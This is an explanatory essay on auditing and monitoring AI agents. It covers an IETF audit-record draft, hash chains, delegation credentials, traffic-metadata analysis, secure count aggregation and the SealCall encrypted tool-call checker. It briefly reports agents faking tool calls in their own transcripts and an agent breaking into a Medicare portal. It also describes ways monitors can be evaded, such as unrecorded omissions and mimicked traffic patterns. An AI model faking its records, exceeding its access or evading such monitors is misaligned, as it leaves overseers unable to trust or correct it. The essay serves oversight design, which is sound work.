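*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which each party keeps its own records and a common identifier links them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The latest version, dated 7 September 2026, still uses placeholder names for its fields and expires on 11 March 2027. Kühlewind and Birkholz, from Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, submitted it as individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

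Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To get a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company's log might show only that its own agent did what the previous one asked.

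The draft describes four types of record:

- An interaction record contains an instruction, an approval, a refusal or a conversation between agents.
- An authorisation transition record shows a change in what the agent may do, such as a new permission or the expiry of an old one.
- A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An action record shows what the agent did at the point where the action took effect.

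Each request also carries an "audit context". This includes a trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to the request. It also lists the parties through whom the authority passed. Ana could use these records to find out whether her agent opened the referral at 10:02 for the appointment or for the expense claim. The records might not show how the diagnosis got into the claim, because the agent could have remembered it from the other task.

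An agent can also put the wrong identifier on a request or misreport what it did. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted and want services to record requests as they arrive. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case faked tool calls in their transcripts, and a record written by the receiving system could have shown the real command.

Two optional measures make the records harder to dispute. Attestation gives evidence about which software produced a record and how it was configured. An independent transparency log, which companies can add to but nobody can delete from, issues a receipt for each record. The insurer could not then deny that the record existed, or show one version to Ana and another to a regulator. Neither measure helps if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The draft covers only checks after the event, so it would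 not stop Ana's agent from disclosing her diagnosis.

### The appointment, record by record

The independent log does not need the text of Ana's letters or messages. It can hold a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the text and that changes if the text does. Applied to Ana's appointment, the draft's design might produce these records:

| Event | Type of record | Who holds it | What the shared record can leave out |
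|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives her instructions | Interaction | Ana or her provider | The text, including the rule about her diagnosis (a hash replaces it) |
| Ana allows access to her calendar and mailbox for a month | Authorisation transition | Her provider | Her name (a pseudonym replaces it) |
| The agent reads the calendar and opens the referral | Action | Her provider and the calendar and mail services | The entries, the letter and the search terms |
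| The agent and the clinic's agent discuss dates | Interaction | Her provider and the clinic | The text, and any identifier that the insurer also sees |
| The clinic's agent passes the scheduling to a contractor | Delegation | The clinic | The contractor's name (a code that only the clinic can look up replaces it) |
| The insurer's agent asks the purpose of the visit, and Ana's agent declines to say | Interaction | Her provider and the insurer | The text |
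| The insurer approves the visit | Action | The insurer | Her name and policy number |
| The agent adds the appointment to her calendar | Action | Her provider and the calendar service | The title of the entry |

An auditor could use the remaining fields to check that the agent stayed within its permissions, finished within the month and wrote only to the clinic and the insurer. The fields would not show whether the agent had named the illness. If Ana and the insurer disagreed about that, either could produce the message for the auditor to check against the hash from January. The auditor would then read one message instead of Ana's mailbox. Her provider could still read everything it could before.

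The identifiers need as much care as the text. The draft's sample records use "user-123" and "agent-42" throughout. If the clinic, the insurer and the calendar service all received these labels, they could combine what they knew about Ana. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving her a different identifier for each service when the services do not need to match records, or encrypting the common identifier so that only an auditor can read it.

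They also warn that the audit context can reveal roughly how large a task is and who took part in it earlier. If Ana let the clinic's agent request the approval itself, the list of parties sent to the insurer would include the clinic. If the clinic treats only one illness, the audit trail would then reveal that Ana has that illness, which she had told her agent to withhold. A code could replace the clinic's name, as long as the insurer didn't need the name to approve the visit. Even a log that contains only hashes shows that something happened at a certain time.

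### How a hash chain exposes changes

A company that controls its own log can rewrite it after a complaint. A hash chain makes this harder by computing each record's hash from the record and the hash before it. In simplified form:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the two inputs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' permissions. The system uses such a chain and numbers the rows so that a gap is visible.

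Suppose record 3 in the insurer's log shows that its agent asked why Ana needed the appointment. In March the insurer changes the record to show that the agent asked for her policy number. The record no longer matches its hash. If the insurer replaces that hash, record 4's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one. The insurer could make the forgery consistent by recomputing every hash to the end of the log. Detecting this requires someone outside the company to have kept a copy of the original hash of record 3 or a later record. Changes made before the company deposits the first such copy leave no trace, so daily deposits protect the log much better than yearly ones.

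*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping. It also notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates, uses a related structure called a Merkle tree. To build one, the computer hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that Ana's record is among a million, the insurer needs to show only that record and about 20 hashes. This suits a rule that gives an auditor one record on request, because the auditor doesn't see other customers' records.

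Neither structure can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes chained records of agents' decisions, claims that an auditor could verify that its log is complete without trusting the operator, but that can be true only of records that entered the log.

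This makes misconduct easier to prove than good conduct. One authenticated message in which Ana's agent names her illness is enough to show that it broke her rule, but an auditor would need independent records of every channel the agent could have used to show that it never did so.

### Why hashing a diagnosis does not hide it

An insurer's employee who finds the hash of Ana's diagnosis can work out the diagnosis by guessing. A laptop could hash a list of 100,000 diagnoses in less than a second, and the employee could then look for the match. The employee could also see which other customers had the same illness, since the same word always gives the same hash. A short message built from a standard phrase is nearly as easy to guess. Nobody can recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash if the hash function is good.

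The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the computer adds to the diagnosis before hashing it. A 128-bit random salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. Ana's provider keeps the salt secret and reveals it with the diagnosis only if an auditor needs to check the record. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz recommends hashes but doesn't mention salts, which is a serious gap if companies hash short fields.

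Salts also help with deletion. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old records but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks and shows that a decision took place. If a surviving hash comes from an unsalted diagnosis, anyone can still guess the diagnosis after the company erases the content. If the company used a salt and destroys every copy of the salt, the hash reveals almost nothing. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft protocol for people and agents who work together, advises against putting unnecessary personal content directly into permanent records, and acknowledges that it has not fully solved how to keep such records confidential.

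### Credentials that prove an agent's authority

Even an intact log is of limited use if it doesn't show who acted. Services often record an agent's request as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in to websites. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents use the same key, the log may not show which of them opened a letter.

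Delegation credentials are meant to fix this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital documents called tokens. The first, from the company that handles Ana's sign-in, identifies her. The second identifies and describes her agent. The third, which Ana signs, refers to the other two by their hashes and states what the agent may do and until when. The insurer's agent can check all three before it discusses her policy. South and colleagues point out that without such checks, an impostor could pose as a hospital's agent and submit false claims to an insurer.

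If the agent showed every token in full, the clinic would learn more than it needs. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials, signed digital certificates that let the holder reveal some statements and withhold others. In one common design, the issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each statement, and the holder reveals the value and salt only for the statements it wants to show. Ana's agent could prove to the clinic that it may book an appointment this month without giving her policy number, and show the insurer that number without revealing that it can also access her mailbox. Neither company would need to see the rule about her diagnosis, which may name the illness.

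The agent would need a fresh credential for each company, because two companies that received the same signed list could compare copies and recognise the same person. The clinic and the insurer already know Ana's name, so fresh credentials would help more with services that don't need to know who she is.

The sign-in company is another privacy risk. If the proposal is built on today's sign-in systems, a company such as Google takes part whenever the agent connects to a new service, so it could build a profile of everything the agent does for Ana. South and colleagues call this a potential "single point of surveillance". Verifiable credentials don't depend on one company in the same way, but developers would have to do more work to renew and cancel them.

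Authority is hard to cancel once an agent has passed it on. If Ana withdraws her permission, a contractor's agent three steps away may hold a token that still works offline. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, so that a late cancellation does less damage. Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed standard exists for checking a delegation chain with several steps.

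Payment systems already use similar methods. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs one mandate for the general request and another for the specific purchase. The agent can generate the second mandate itself if the purchase meets conditions set in advance. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists related protocols from Visa and from OpenAI and Stripe. A payment has an amount and a recipient that software can compare with a mandate. Ana's rule about her diagnosis is harder to express in that form, and South and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary-language instructions to enforce security. They would instead restrict the data the agent can reach, but Ana's agent needs her mailbox to find the referral.

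### Logging by level of risk

Keeping detailed records of everything is expensive as well as intrusive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, fetch their credit histories and look for compliance risks. They argue that the bank couldn't practically store and process every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, and that much of this data is spread among companies that don't share it.

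Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies decide how much to log and monitor according to what could go wrong. Companies would monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on a loan application much more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. Companies now tend to decide according to their engineering budgets, a practice Srikumar and Nguyen compare to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They also want a shared log format that specifies from the start what companies record, how long they keep it and who can see it.

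This is sensible for the bank, but a task that looks harmless may not be. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been asked to research medical spending, and a company could easily have put that task in its lowest tier. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves argue that companies need monitoring because they cannot predict every failure. They point to network security, where engineers might log one packet in every 1,000. Sampling at that rate works well for measuring traffic, but it has only a 0.1% chance of catching a given intrusion that fits in a single record.

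Risk tiers can also work against privacy, because high-stakes tasks are often the most private. A mistake in Ana's medical appointment could do more harm than a mistake in her grocery order, so a tiered system would log more about the appointment. A short record like the insurer's, which leaves out the diagnosis, reduces this conflict.

### Do linked records create a dossier?

The strongest privacy objection to audit trails is that they are useful because they link separate actions, and a file linking Ana's appointments, purchases and travel is just what data protection law tries to prevent. South acknowledges that the traceability auditors need also lets someone track a person across services and build a detailed profile. Hashes and pseudonyms don't fully solve this problem, because they leave much of the metadata in place.

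Defenders of audit trails can reply that nobody has to hold the whole file, because the clinic, the insurer and Ana's provider would each keep their own records. If Ana disputed a refusal, an adjudicator could approve access to the records with that task's trace identifier, perhaps a dozen. Using a new trace identifier for each task and a different pseudonym for each service would make it much harder to connect the appointment with her shopping.

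Linking records adds less danger when companies already know Ana by name. A government that could seize the clinic's and the insurer's files could already match them by name and date. A shared identifier makes the matching faster and more reliable, and it does the most harm where Ana would otherwise have been anonymous.

Separate custody offers little protection, however, if one provider runs all three agents, because that provider then holds most of the file regardless of the design. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz also allows each agent's operator to run its own record store, and they accept that this requires more trust in the operator. A court can also override a promise of limited access, as happened in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI. Separation can also make it harder for Ana to get the records she needs, because the company holding them may have already deleted them or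 may be unwilling to help her.

On balance, the reply is convincing for disputes like Ana's, where someone knows that something went wrong and can say which records would settle it. It is much weaker when nobody suspects anything yet. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs, and an adjudicator who demanded a specific reason to open each run would have had no grounds to open the run with the breach.

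## Watching patterns across agents without reading messages

A monitor needs a reason to suspect that something is wrong before it can ask to open a particular record. The contact graph, which shows which agents contact one another, might provide that reason without anybody reading a message. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) examines how much an outsider could learn from the graph and what it would take to hide it.

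### What encryption leaves visible

Dangol, an independent researcher, looks at two protocols that let software from different companies work together. A2A (Agent2Agent), which the Linux Foundation hosts, lets one agent give a task to another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card at a fixed web address, listing what it can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools such as a calendar. Both protocols standardise the content and structure of messages but leave delivery to ordinary web connections.

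Those connections encrypt the text, and newer schemes also prevent message relays from reading it. But a message still needs an address, so anyone watching the connection can see its metadata and, with enough of it, build a contact graph.

Several kinds of company could collect it. Relay operators see the messages they forward, and operators of registries, where agents look up services, see what kind of service an agent looked for. Hosting companies see the traffic to the servers behind them. Dangol traced 1,424 public MCP services and found that 42% sat behind Cloudflare, and 75% behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. None of the three sees the whole graph. But if clinics and insurers chose their hosts independently and in the same proportions, Cloudflare would be in front of both Ana's clinic and her insurer about 18% of the time.

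### Ana's appointment, as an outsider sees it

Suppose Ana's specialist works at an oncology clinic. An observer who cannot read a word of her agent's messages might still record this:

| Time | What the observer sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Several short messages between Ana's agent and the oncology clinic's agent | Someone is asking about an appointment |
| 10:07 | Several messages between Ana's agent and a health insurer's agent | The visit needs approval, so it is probably for a patient |
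| 10:15 | Another exchange with the clinic | The insurer has probably approved the visit |
| 10:16 | One small message to a calendar service | The agent has booked a slot |

Ana's agent has told nobody her diagnosis, yet an employer or lender who bought these records could make a good guess at it. In later records, contact with the clinic every three weeks would suggest chemotherapy, and contact with a lawyer soon after contact with the insurer would suggest that the insurer had turned her down.

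The guess could be wrong, since Ana might be booking for her mother. It may also be hard to link the records to Ana. If her provider runs thousands of agents behind one internet address, an outsider sees only that somebody's agent contacted the clinic. The records become much more dangerous if her agent has a lasting identifier that outsiders can see.

The connection between a person and her agent can leak information too. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that identifies which agent someone is using from the pattern of encrypted traffic, then infers personal attributes from the agents that person uses over time. According to Dangol, it identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no missed or mistaken identifications. If Ana used an agent made for cancer patients, an observer might infer that she has cancer without seeing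 the agent contact the clinic.

### Why agents' contacts may reveal more than people's

A telephone record might show that Ana rang a hospital's main switchboard, but an agent is more likely to contact a service whose Agent Card describes it as booking oncology appointments. Agents also tend to work through tasks in a regular order and without long breaks, so the first steps can reveal the later ones. Dangol gives the example of an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service and then contacts services for settling payments and reviewing contracts. An observer could guess that somebody was preparing a cross-border deal before it went through.

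The observer could also act on the guess. Agents often make bookings or payments without a person reviewing each step, and an observer's software can act just as fast. While Ana's agent was waiting for the insurer's approval, an observer who had recognised the start of a booking could take the clinic's last free slot.

These are plausible reasons to think that agents' contacts reveal more than people's, but Dangol did not measure the difference. Dangol did compare agents with microservices, the small programs that together run a large website, and found that the agents' traffic revealed less. The same method identified 66% of the agents' tasks and 92% of the microservices' tasks. Dangol therefore emphasizes who can watch the traffic. Microservices mostly exchange messages inside one company, which already knows what they are doing, whereas agents' messages cross between companies that may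 not trust one another.

### How well metadata identifies a task

The main test used sample agents from the A2A project, running on real OpenAI and Gemini models. Dangol combined them into nine types of task, each with three versions that used different sets of agents, and recorded 270 runs. A classifier that saw only metadata, with no labels showing what each agent could do, identified the right type 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It reached its full accuracy after seeing the first 40% of a run.

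When Dangol tested the classifier on versions of tasks that it had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 18%. It had learned to recognise particular routines and could not identify the purpose of a new one. This limitation does little to protect Ana, because thousands of agents may book specialist appointments in much the same way as hers.

Dangol also showed that an observer could profit from such predictions. In one experiment, an agent began a task and then bid for one of several items. The observer used metadata from the start of the task to predict which item the agent wanted, and bid for it first. Over 100 rounds, the observer won essentially every valuable item, while a competitor that guessed won 17%. This was a closed test with a prize that Dangol made scarce on purpose, so it shows the attack can work but not how often it would succeed against real services.

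### Hiding the graph, and what it costs

Dangol proposes several defences that work best together. An agent can use a fresh identifier for each task, so that observers cannot link its tasks. It can pad its messages to the same size and send them at a steady pace. It can look up services privately, without revealing to the registry which services it is looking for. It can send dummy messages until every task looks the same from outside.

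Dangol tested combinations of these defences on six types of task, against a classifier trained on the protected traffic. Random guessing would have been right 17% of the time.

| Defence | Tasks identified | Data sent, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1× |
| Rounding message sizes up | 99% | 1.5× |
| Occasional bursts of dummy messages | 98% | 1.2× |
| Fresh identifiers, equal sizes and steady timing | 37% | 4.9× |
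| A constant stream of real and dummy messages, with fresh identifiers | 17% | 16.2× |

Defences that add little overhead fail because each leaves other clues in place. Tor, a network that hides the route a message takes, made tasks 22 times slower in a separate test, and the classifier still identified 65% of them when the agents also used fresh identifiers. Dangol's padding and steady timing worked better but increased the delay to about six times the normal level, so a whole task took 1.6 seconds instead of roughly a quarter of a second. A company whose agents trade shares would probably notice the extra time, though Ana hardly would.

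Ana's provider could not solve the problem alone. In a simulation where half of the services adopted the defences, the classifier still identified 91% of tasks. Fresh identifiers also conflict with A2A's usual sign-in methods, which rely on an agent having a lasting identity. Dangol suggests replacing those methods with credentials that prove what an agent is allowed to do without revealing its identity, like those that would let Ana's agent prove it may book an appointment.

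Oversight has a more awkward problem, because a defence that stops a stranger from recognising Ana's booking also stops an outside monitor from recognising a thousand fraudulent bookings.

### What a monitor could look for

One useful sign is that many agents suddenly contact the same target. Suppose about 40 agents contact Ana's clinic in a normal hour, but 4,000 do this morning. A monitor could detect this from counts alone, without revealing anybody's name or diagnosis. If those agents are hoarding appointment slots, somebody can warn the clinic before it is fully booked.

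Innocent events will produce the same pattern. A newspaper might report that the clinic has opened a screening programme, or a popular agent might receive an update that makes it check for cancellations every few minutes. The rest of the graph could help distinguish these events from hoarding, because a patient's agent will often then contact an insurer and a calendar service. But someone who knew about this check could program the hoarding agents to do the same.

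Correlated pricing is harder to judge. Suppose five private clinics use agents to set their prices, and all five raise the price of a scan by 12% within an hour. The prices are public, and the contact graph could show whether the agents had contacted one another, or the same pricing service, shortly before. Even if they had, the clinics might be innocent, for example if a supplier had just raised the price of a drug they all need. The agents could also keep prices high by watching one another's published prices, which would leave no contact to find. Contact shown in the graph would therefore justify an inquiry by a competition regulator, but it wouldn't prove an agreement.

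A monitor that tried to recognise harmful tasks by their shape would raise many more false alarms. Dangol's results imply that if the classifier picked the 30 runs most likely to be of a given type, about 20 would be right. The other ten, about 4% of the 240 runs of other types, would be false alarms. If one task in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, a monitor checking 100,000 tasks would catch about 67 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 4,200 others. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful tasks, and the classifier might not recognise a new kind of misuse at all.

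A monitor can count contacts with one target without guessing what each agent is doing. However, there may be no single provider with the full count.

### How three providers can add up their counts in secret

Suppose somebody uses agents at three providers to hoard slots at the clinic. In one hour, 12 agents from provider A, 30 from provider B and 8 from provider C contact the clinic. If each provider investigates only when its own hourly count reaches 45, none of them will notice the hoarding, although the total is 50.

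They could tell one another their counts, but this might reveal how much business each does, and a very small count might point to a particular customer. Secure multi-party computation lets them find the total without exchanging the counts. The simplest method, additive secret sharing, works as follows.

1. Each provider splits its count into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that all three add up to its count once it ignores the hundreds. A sum of 212, for instance, becomes 12.
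2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.
3. Each provider adds up the three shares it now holds, again ignoring the hundreds, and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced results to get the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 47 | 81 | 84 | 12 |
| B's count | 65 | 9 | 56 | 30 |
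| C's count | 23 | 70 | 15 | 8 |
| Announced result | 35 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Provider A receives only the number 65 from B. A learns nothing about B's count from this, because B's other two shares could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99 with equal likelihood. A real system would use a range much larger than 100, so that the total could never exceed it.

The total still reveals some information. Provider A can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C had 38 between them. If A and B share their counts, they can work out that C had 8. With only two providers, each would learn the other's exact count, so the method protects providers better when more of them take part.

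It also works only if the providers are semi-honest. If C wanted to protect a large customer, it could enter 0 instead of 8. The total would be 42, so the providers would not investigate, and they could not tell from the arithmetic that C had lied.

### Systems that already count this way

*Prio* (2017), by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, adapts secret sharing to large numbers of people. Each person's device splits its value among a few servers, which add up their shares and combine the results. In the simple version of this scheme, a single dishonest device could ruin the total by sending random numbers, so Prio lets each device attach a zero-knowledge proof that its value is within the permitted range.

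The IETF is developing a standard for systems of this kind, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). The draft *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, October 2026) uses two servers. Neither server sees anyone's individual value as long as at least one of them follows the protocol, but the total is reliable only if both do.

The servers release a total only when enough reports have arrived, and they release each batch once, so nobody can compare the totals from before and after Ana's report. They can also add noise to achieve differential privacy. An attacker might still get around the minimum by submitting fake reports. If a batch needs 100 reports, someone who submits 99 reports of zero can read the remaining person's value from the total. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest checking that reports come from real users, which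 is difficult for services that people can use without signing in.

Metadata can also expose private information. If an agent sends a report only after it contacts an oncology clinic, the report's arrival reveals the contact even if the report is encrypted. The draft recommends that devices report at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened, or send their reports through a proxy that hides their source.

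These systems are already in large-scale use. The nonprofit behind the web security project Let's Encrypt says its Divvi Up service has run DAP for more than three years and processed 4.5 billion reports. It estimates that one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month to run at 100 million reports a week, or roughly $5 per million reports. Firefox uses Divvi Up. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023), which announced the partnership, stresses that the two servers must belong to independent organisations.

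The overhead is low partly because the calculations are simple. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* explains that DAP handles sums, counts and histograms, while methods that can compute anything have far too much overhead at this scale. The three providers might prefer to learn only whether their total had reached 45, which would reveal less than the total itself, but that would take a more complicated calculation.

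A monitor may also not know which target to count. An IETF (2022) draft describes Poplar1, a method for finding the most common entries among many people's private ones, such as their browsers' home pages. With agents, it could reveal that an unusual number had contacted the same clinic, even if nobody had thought to watch it. But Poplar1 normally narrows down the entries by aggregating the same reports several times, and the current DAP draft lets the servers aggregate each report only once. For now, a monitor using DAP would probably have to list the possible targets in advance.

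### Applying the method to agents

A search found no use of these protocols to monitor agents' traffic. The closest proposal was *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. It would let companies improve their agents by learning from one another's data without pooling it, but it is not designed to detect misconduct.

The builder of such a monitor would have to decide who sends the reports. If each agent reported its own contacts, an agent that was hoarding slots could report none. DAP can check that a number is within range, but not that it is true. Providers could give more reliable counts from their own records, but they would still be able to read everything they can read today. Agents that people run on their own hardware would be missing from the count unless the clinics reported them.

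The clinics may be the better source, because each clinic already knows how many agents contact it and could report a surge without help from any provider. Counting across providers is more useful when one group of agents spreads its activity thinly over many clinics. But the providers then need to establish that the same people are behind the agents, which they can't do from a total alone.

A total of 50 is therefore only a reason to look further. Each provider would have to open some of its own records to learn which agents made the contacts and whether they were working together, and it would need a rule about when it may do so. The count would also miss the programming job that an attacker split between two models, because one request to each of two providers is not unusual.

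Counts cannot show whether Ana's agent disclosed her diagnosis in a message to the insurer. Reading the messages might not show this either. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) proves that observing messages alone cannot certify how much private information they carry, though restricting their form can limit it.

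## SealCall: checking a tool call while it is encrypted

To tell whether Ana's agent is about to give the insurer her diagnosis, a monitor has to compare the agent's message with her instructions. If she hires an outside company to do this, the company can read both too. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose that the company compare them while they are encrypted, without learning what they contain. They built a system called SealCall to test this.

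### Why an outside check exposes the user

Luo and colleagues expect people to buy safety checks for agents from specialists, as many companies already buy threat detection. A specialist can keep up with new attacks and use what it learns from many customers. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer would otherwise have to set up and maintain the protections alone.

However, the check needs a lot of context. Luo and colleagues give the example of an office agent that may read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge an outgoing email, the auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the text and the source of the text. The auditor would see the company's internal costs even if it blocked the email to the customer. In Ana's case, the auditor would receive her rule about the diagnosis, the relevant part of the referral, and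 the draft reply to the insurer.

SealCall divides the work into three domains. The agent proposes a tool call. A controller on the user's side reads the call and its context, encrypts what the auditor needs, holds the only decryption key, and decides whether the call goes ahead. The audit service receives and returns encrypted numbers, but it cannot decrypt them, and it cannot release or stop a call.

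### From a tool call to a verdict

Suppose Ana's agent has drafted a reply that names her illness. SealCall would check it as follows.

1. The controller keeps Ana's instructions and the exact call, and searches the agent's earlier activity for the values that appear in the call, such as the insurer's address. It keeps short passages around some of the matches and notes where each came from. In tests, this cut the text to about a fifth of its original length.
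2. A small language model on the user's side turns the text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The controller adds features such as which tool the agent is using and whether each value came from the user or from an outside source. A trained formula then compresses everything into 128 or 256 numbers.
3. The controller encrypts the vector and sends it to the audit service. Encryption is necessary because earlier research has shown that such vectors can reveal much of the original text.
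4. The service holds encrypted vectors for known unsafe calls. It computes how similar Ana's vector is to each of them and returns the encrypted results.
5. The controller decrypts the similarities, takes the largest, and blocks the call if it reaches a threshold.

SealCall measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It scales every vector to length 1, so two vectors that point the same way score 1 and two unrelated ones score about 0.

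If each vector had only three numbers, Ana's call might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). An unsafe example in which an agent sent a private record to the wrong person might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and another in which an agent deleted files might be (0, 0, 1).

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) = 0.96

(0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0

The larger result is 0.96. If the threshold is 0.7, the controller blocks the call.

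The check would be useless if an agent could submit a harmless call and then send a different one. The controller therefore saves the call before the check and releases only the saved copy. It also confirms that the circumstances it recorded haven't changed. If the result is late, malformed or left over from an earlier check, the call stays blocked. SealCall passed all 36 tests of this mechanism.

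### How the server computes on numbers it cannot read

A toy example shows how a server can do arithmetic on hidden numbers. Ana wants a server to add 3 and 4. She adds a secret 1,000 to the first number and a secret 2,000 to the second, and sends 1,003 and 2,004. The server returns 3,007. Ana subtracts 3,000 and gets 7. Homomorphic encryption hides the numbers much more securely, and it allows multiplication as well as addition.

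SealCall uses a scheme called CKKS, which works on decimal numbers and gives approximate answers. For two encrypted numbers,

Dec(Enc(a) + Enc(b)) ≈ a + b

Dec(Enc(a) × Enc(b)) ≈ a × b

Here Enc means encrypt and Dec means decrypt. CKKS packs many numbers into one encrypted message, or ciphertext, and can add or multiply all of them at once. It can also rotate them, moving each number to the next position. In the example, the server multiplies the two encrypted vectors to get an encrypted (0.48, 0.48, 0), then sums the entries using rotations and additions to get an encrypted 0.96.

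Each encryption adds fresh randomness, so the same vector produces a different ciphertext at every check. The service therefore can't identify Ana's diagnosis by encrypting a list of illnesses and looking for a match, a method that would work against an unsalted hash.

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee et al., 2026) describes two important limits of CKKS. Each multiplication typically uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when the allowance runs out, refreshing the ciphertext takes a lot of computation. CKKS also can't directly compare two numbers, so a server must approximate the comparison with a long series of multiplications and additions. SealCall avoids both problems because the server does little more than one round of multiplication, and the controller takes the maximum and applies the threshold.

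In SealCall's standard configuration, the largest approximation error in a final score was about 0.0000015, which could change a verdict only if the score was almost exactly at the threshold. Encrypted and unencrypted verdicts agreed in all 760 records that Luo and colleagues compared. The records covered several scoring methods and included each query in two response formats.

### How often the verdict is right

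The encrypted check therefore gives the same results as the unencrypted one, including its mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured those mistakes on 1,252 recorded tool calls from two public collections of agent tests. People had labelled 717 of the calls safe and 535 unsafe.

SealCall achieved a mean F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked calls that really were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe calls that the system blocked):

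F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SealCall's score corresponds to blocking about 445 of the 535 unsafe calls and about 80 of the 717 safe ones. At that rate, if an agent made 100 safe calls a day, SealCall would block about 11 of them.

Luo and colleagues also tried a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%. On new calls, the false alarm rate was 15%. It was 26% for safe calls that sent something to someone, which are the calls Ana most needs to get through. SealCall caught 90% of the unsafe calls that sent something to someone.

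Two standard classifiers did better with the same input:

| Scoring method | F1 | Safe calls wrongly blocked | Time for one encrypted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's similarity to unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 seconds |

Logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, was more accurate and faster than SealCall's own scorer. The advantage of SealCall's scorer is that it can show the user which unsafe example a blocked call resembled. But in two of the five rounds of testing, the selected configuration contained only one example, so every alarm would have pointed to that example. The scorer's weak results do not count much against the wider proposal, because the controller and the service could use logistic regression instead.

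The benchmark is a bigger concern, because an auditor could have matched SealCall on it using only a list of tool names, without access to users' text, even in encrypted form. A simple classifier based on the tool's name had an F1 of 0.846, while SealCall's was 0.812 with the threshold meant to limit false alarms. SealCall's F1 fell to 0.769 without the numbers that represent the text, and to 0.718 without the features that describe the tool and its inputs.

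### The same call with different permission

A tool's name cannot show whether Ana allowed her agent to mention her illness. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of distinction with 80 invented situations. In each, they kept the proposed call and the history the same but wrote two versions of the user's instructions, one that permitted the call and one that forbade it. They worded each version two ways, which made four verdicts per situation.

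SealCall did not get all four verdicts right in any of the 80 situations. Random guessing would do so in five, on average. Within a single wording, SealCall judged both the permitted and the forbidden call correctly only about 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It does worse than chance because it usually gives both calls the same verdict.

The other methods that Luo and colleagues tried, including logistic regression, failed in the same way, so encryption is not the cause. A program written to parse the invented sentences got everything right, so the necessary information was in the text. It seems to have been lost, or given too little weight, when SealCall turned the text into numbers and scored them. The situations used only a few sentence patterns, so results on real instructions may differ.

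SealCall performed much better when only the wording changed. Luo and colleagues had an AI model rephrase 100 tasks twice, and F1 stayed at about 0.79. SealCall can therefore recognise that a call resembles past problem calls, however the user phrases the task, but Ana wants to know whether this particular disclosure broke her rule. A language model might judge that better, but it would have to read the text unencrypted, perhaps inside sealed hardware.

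### Time and data

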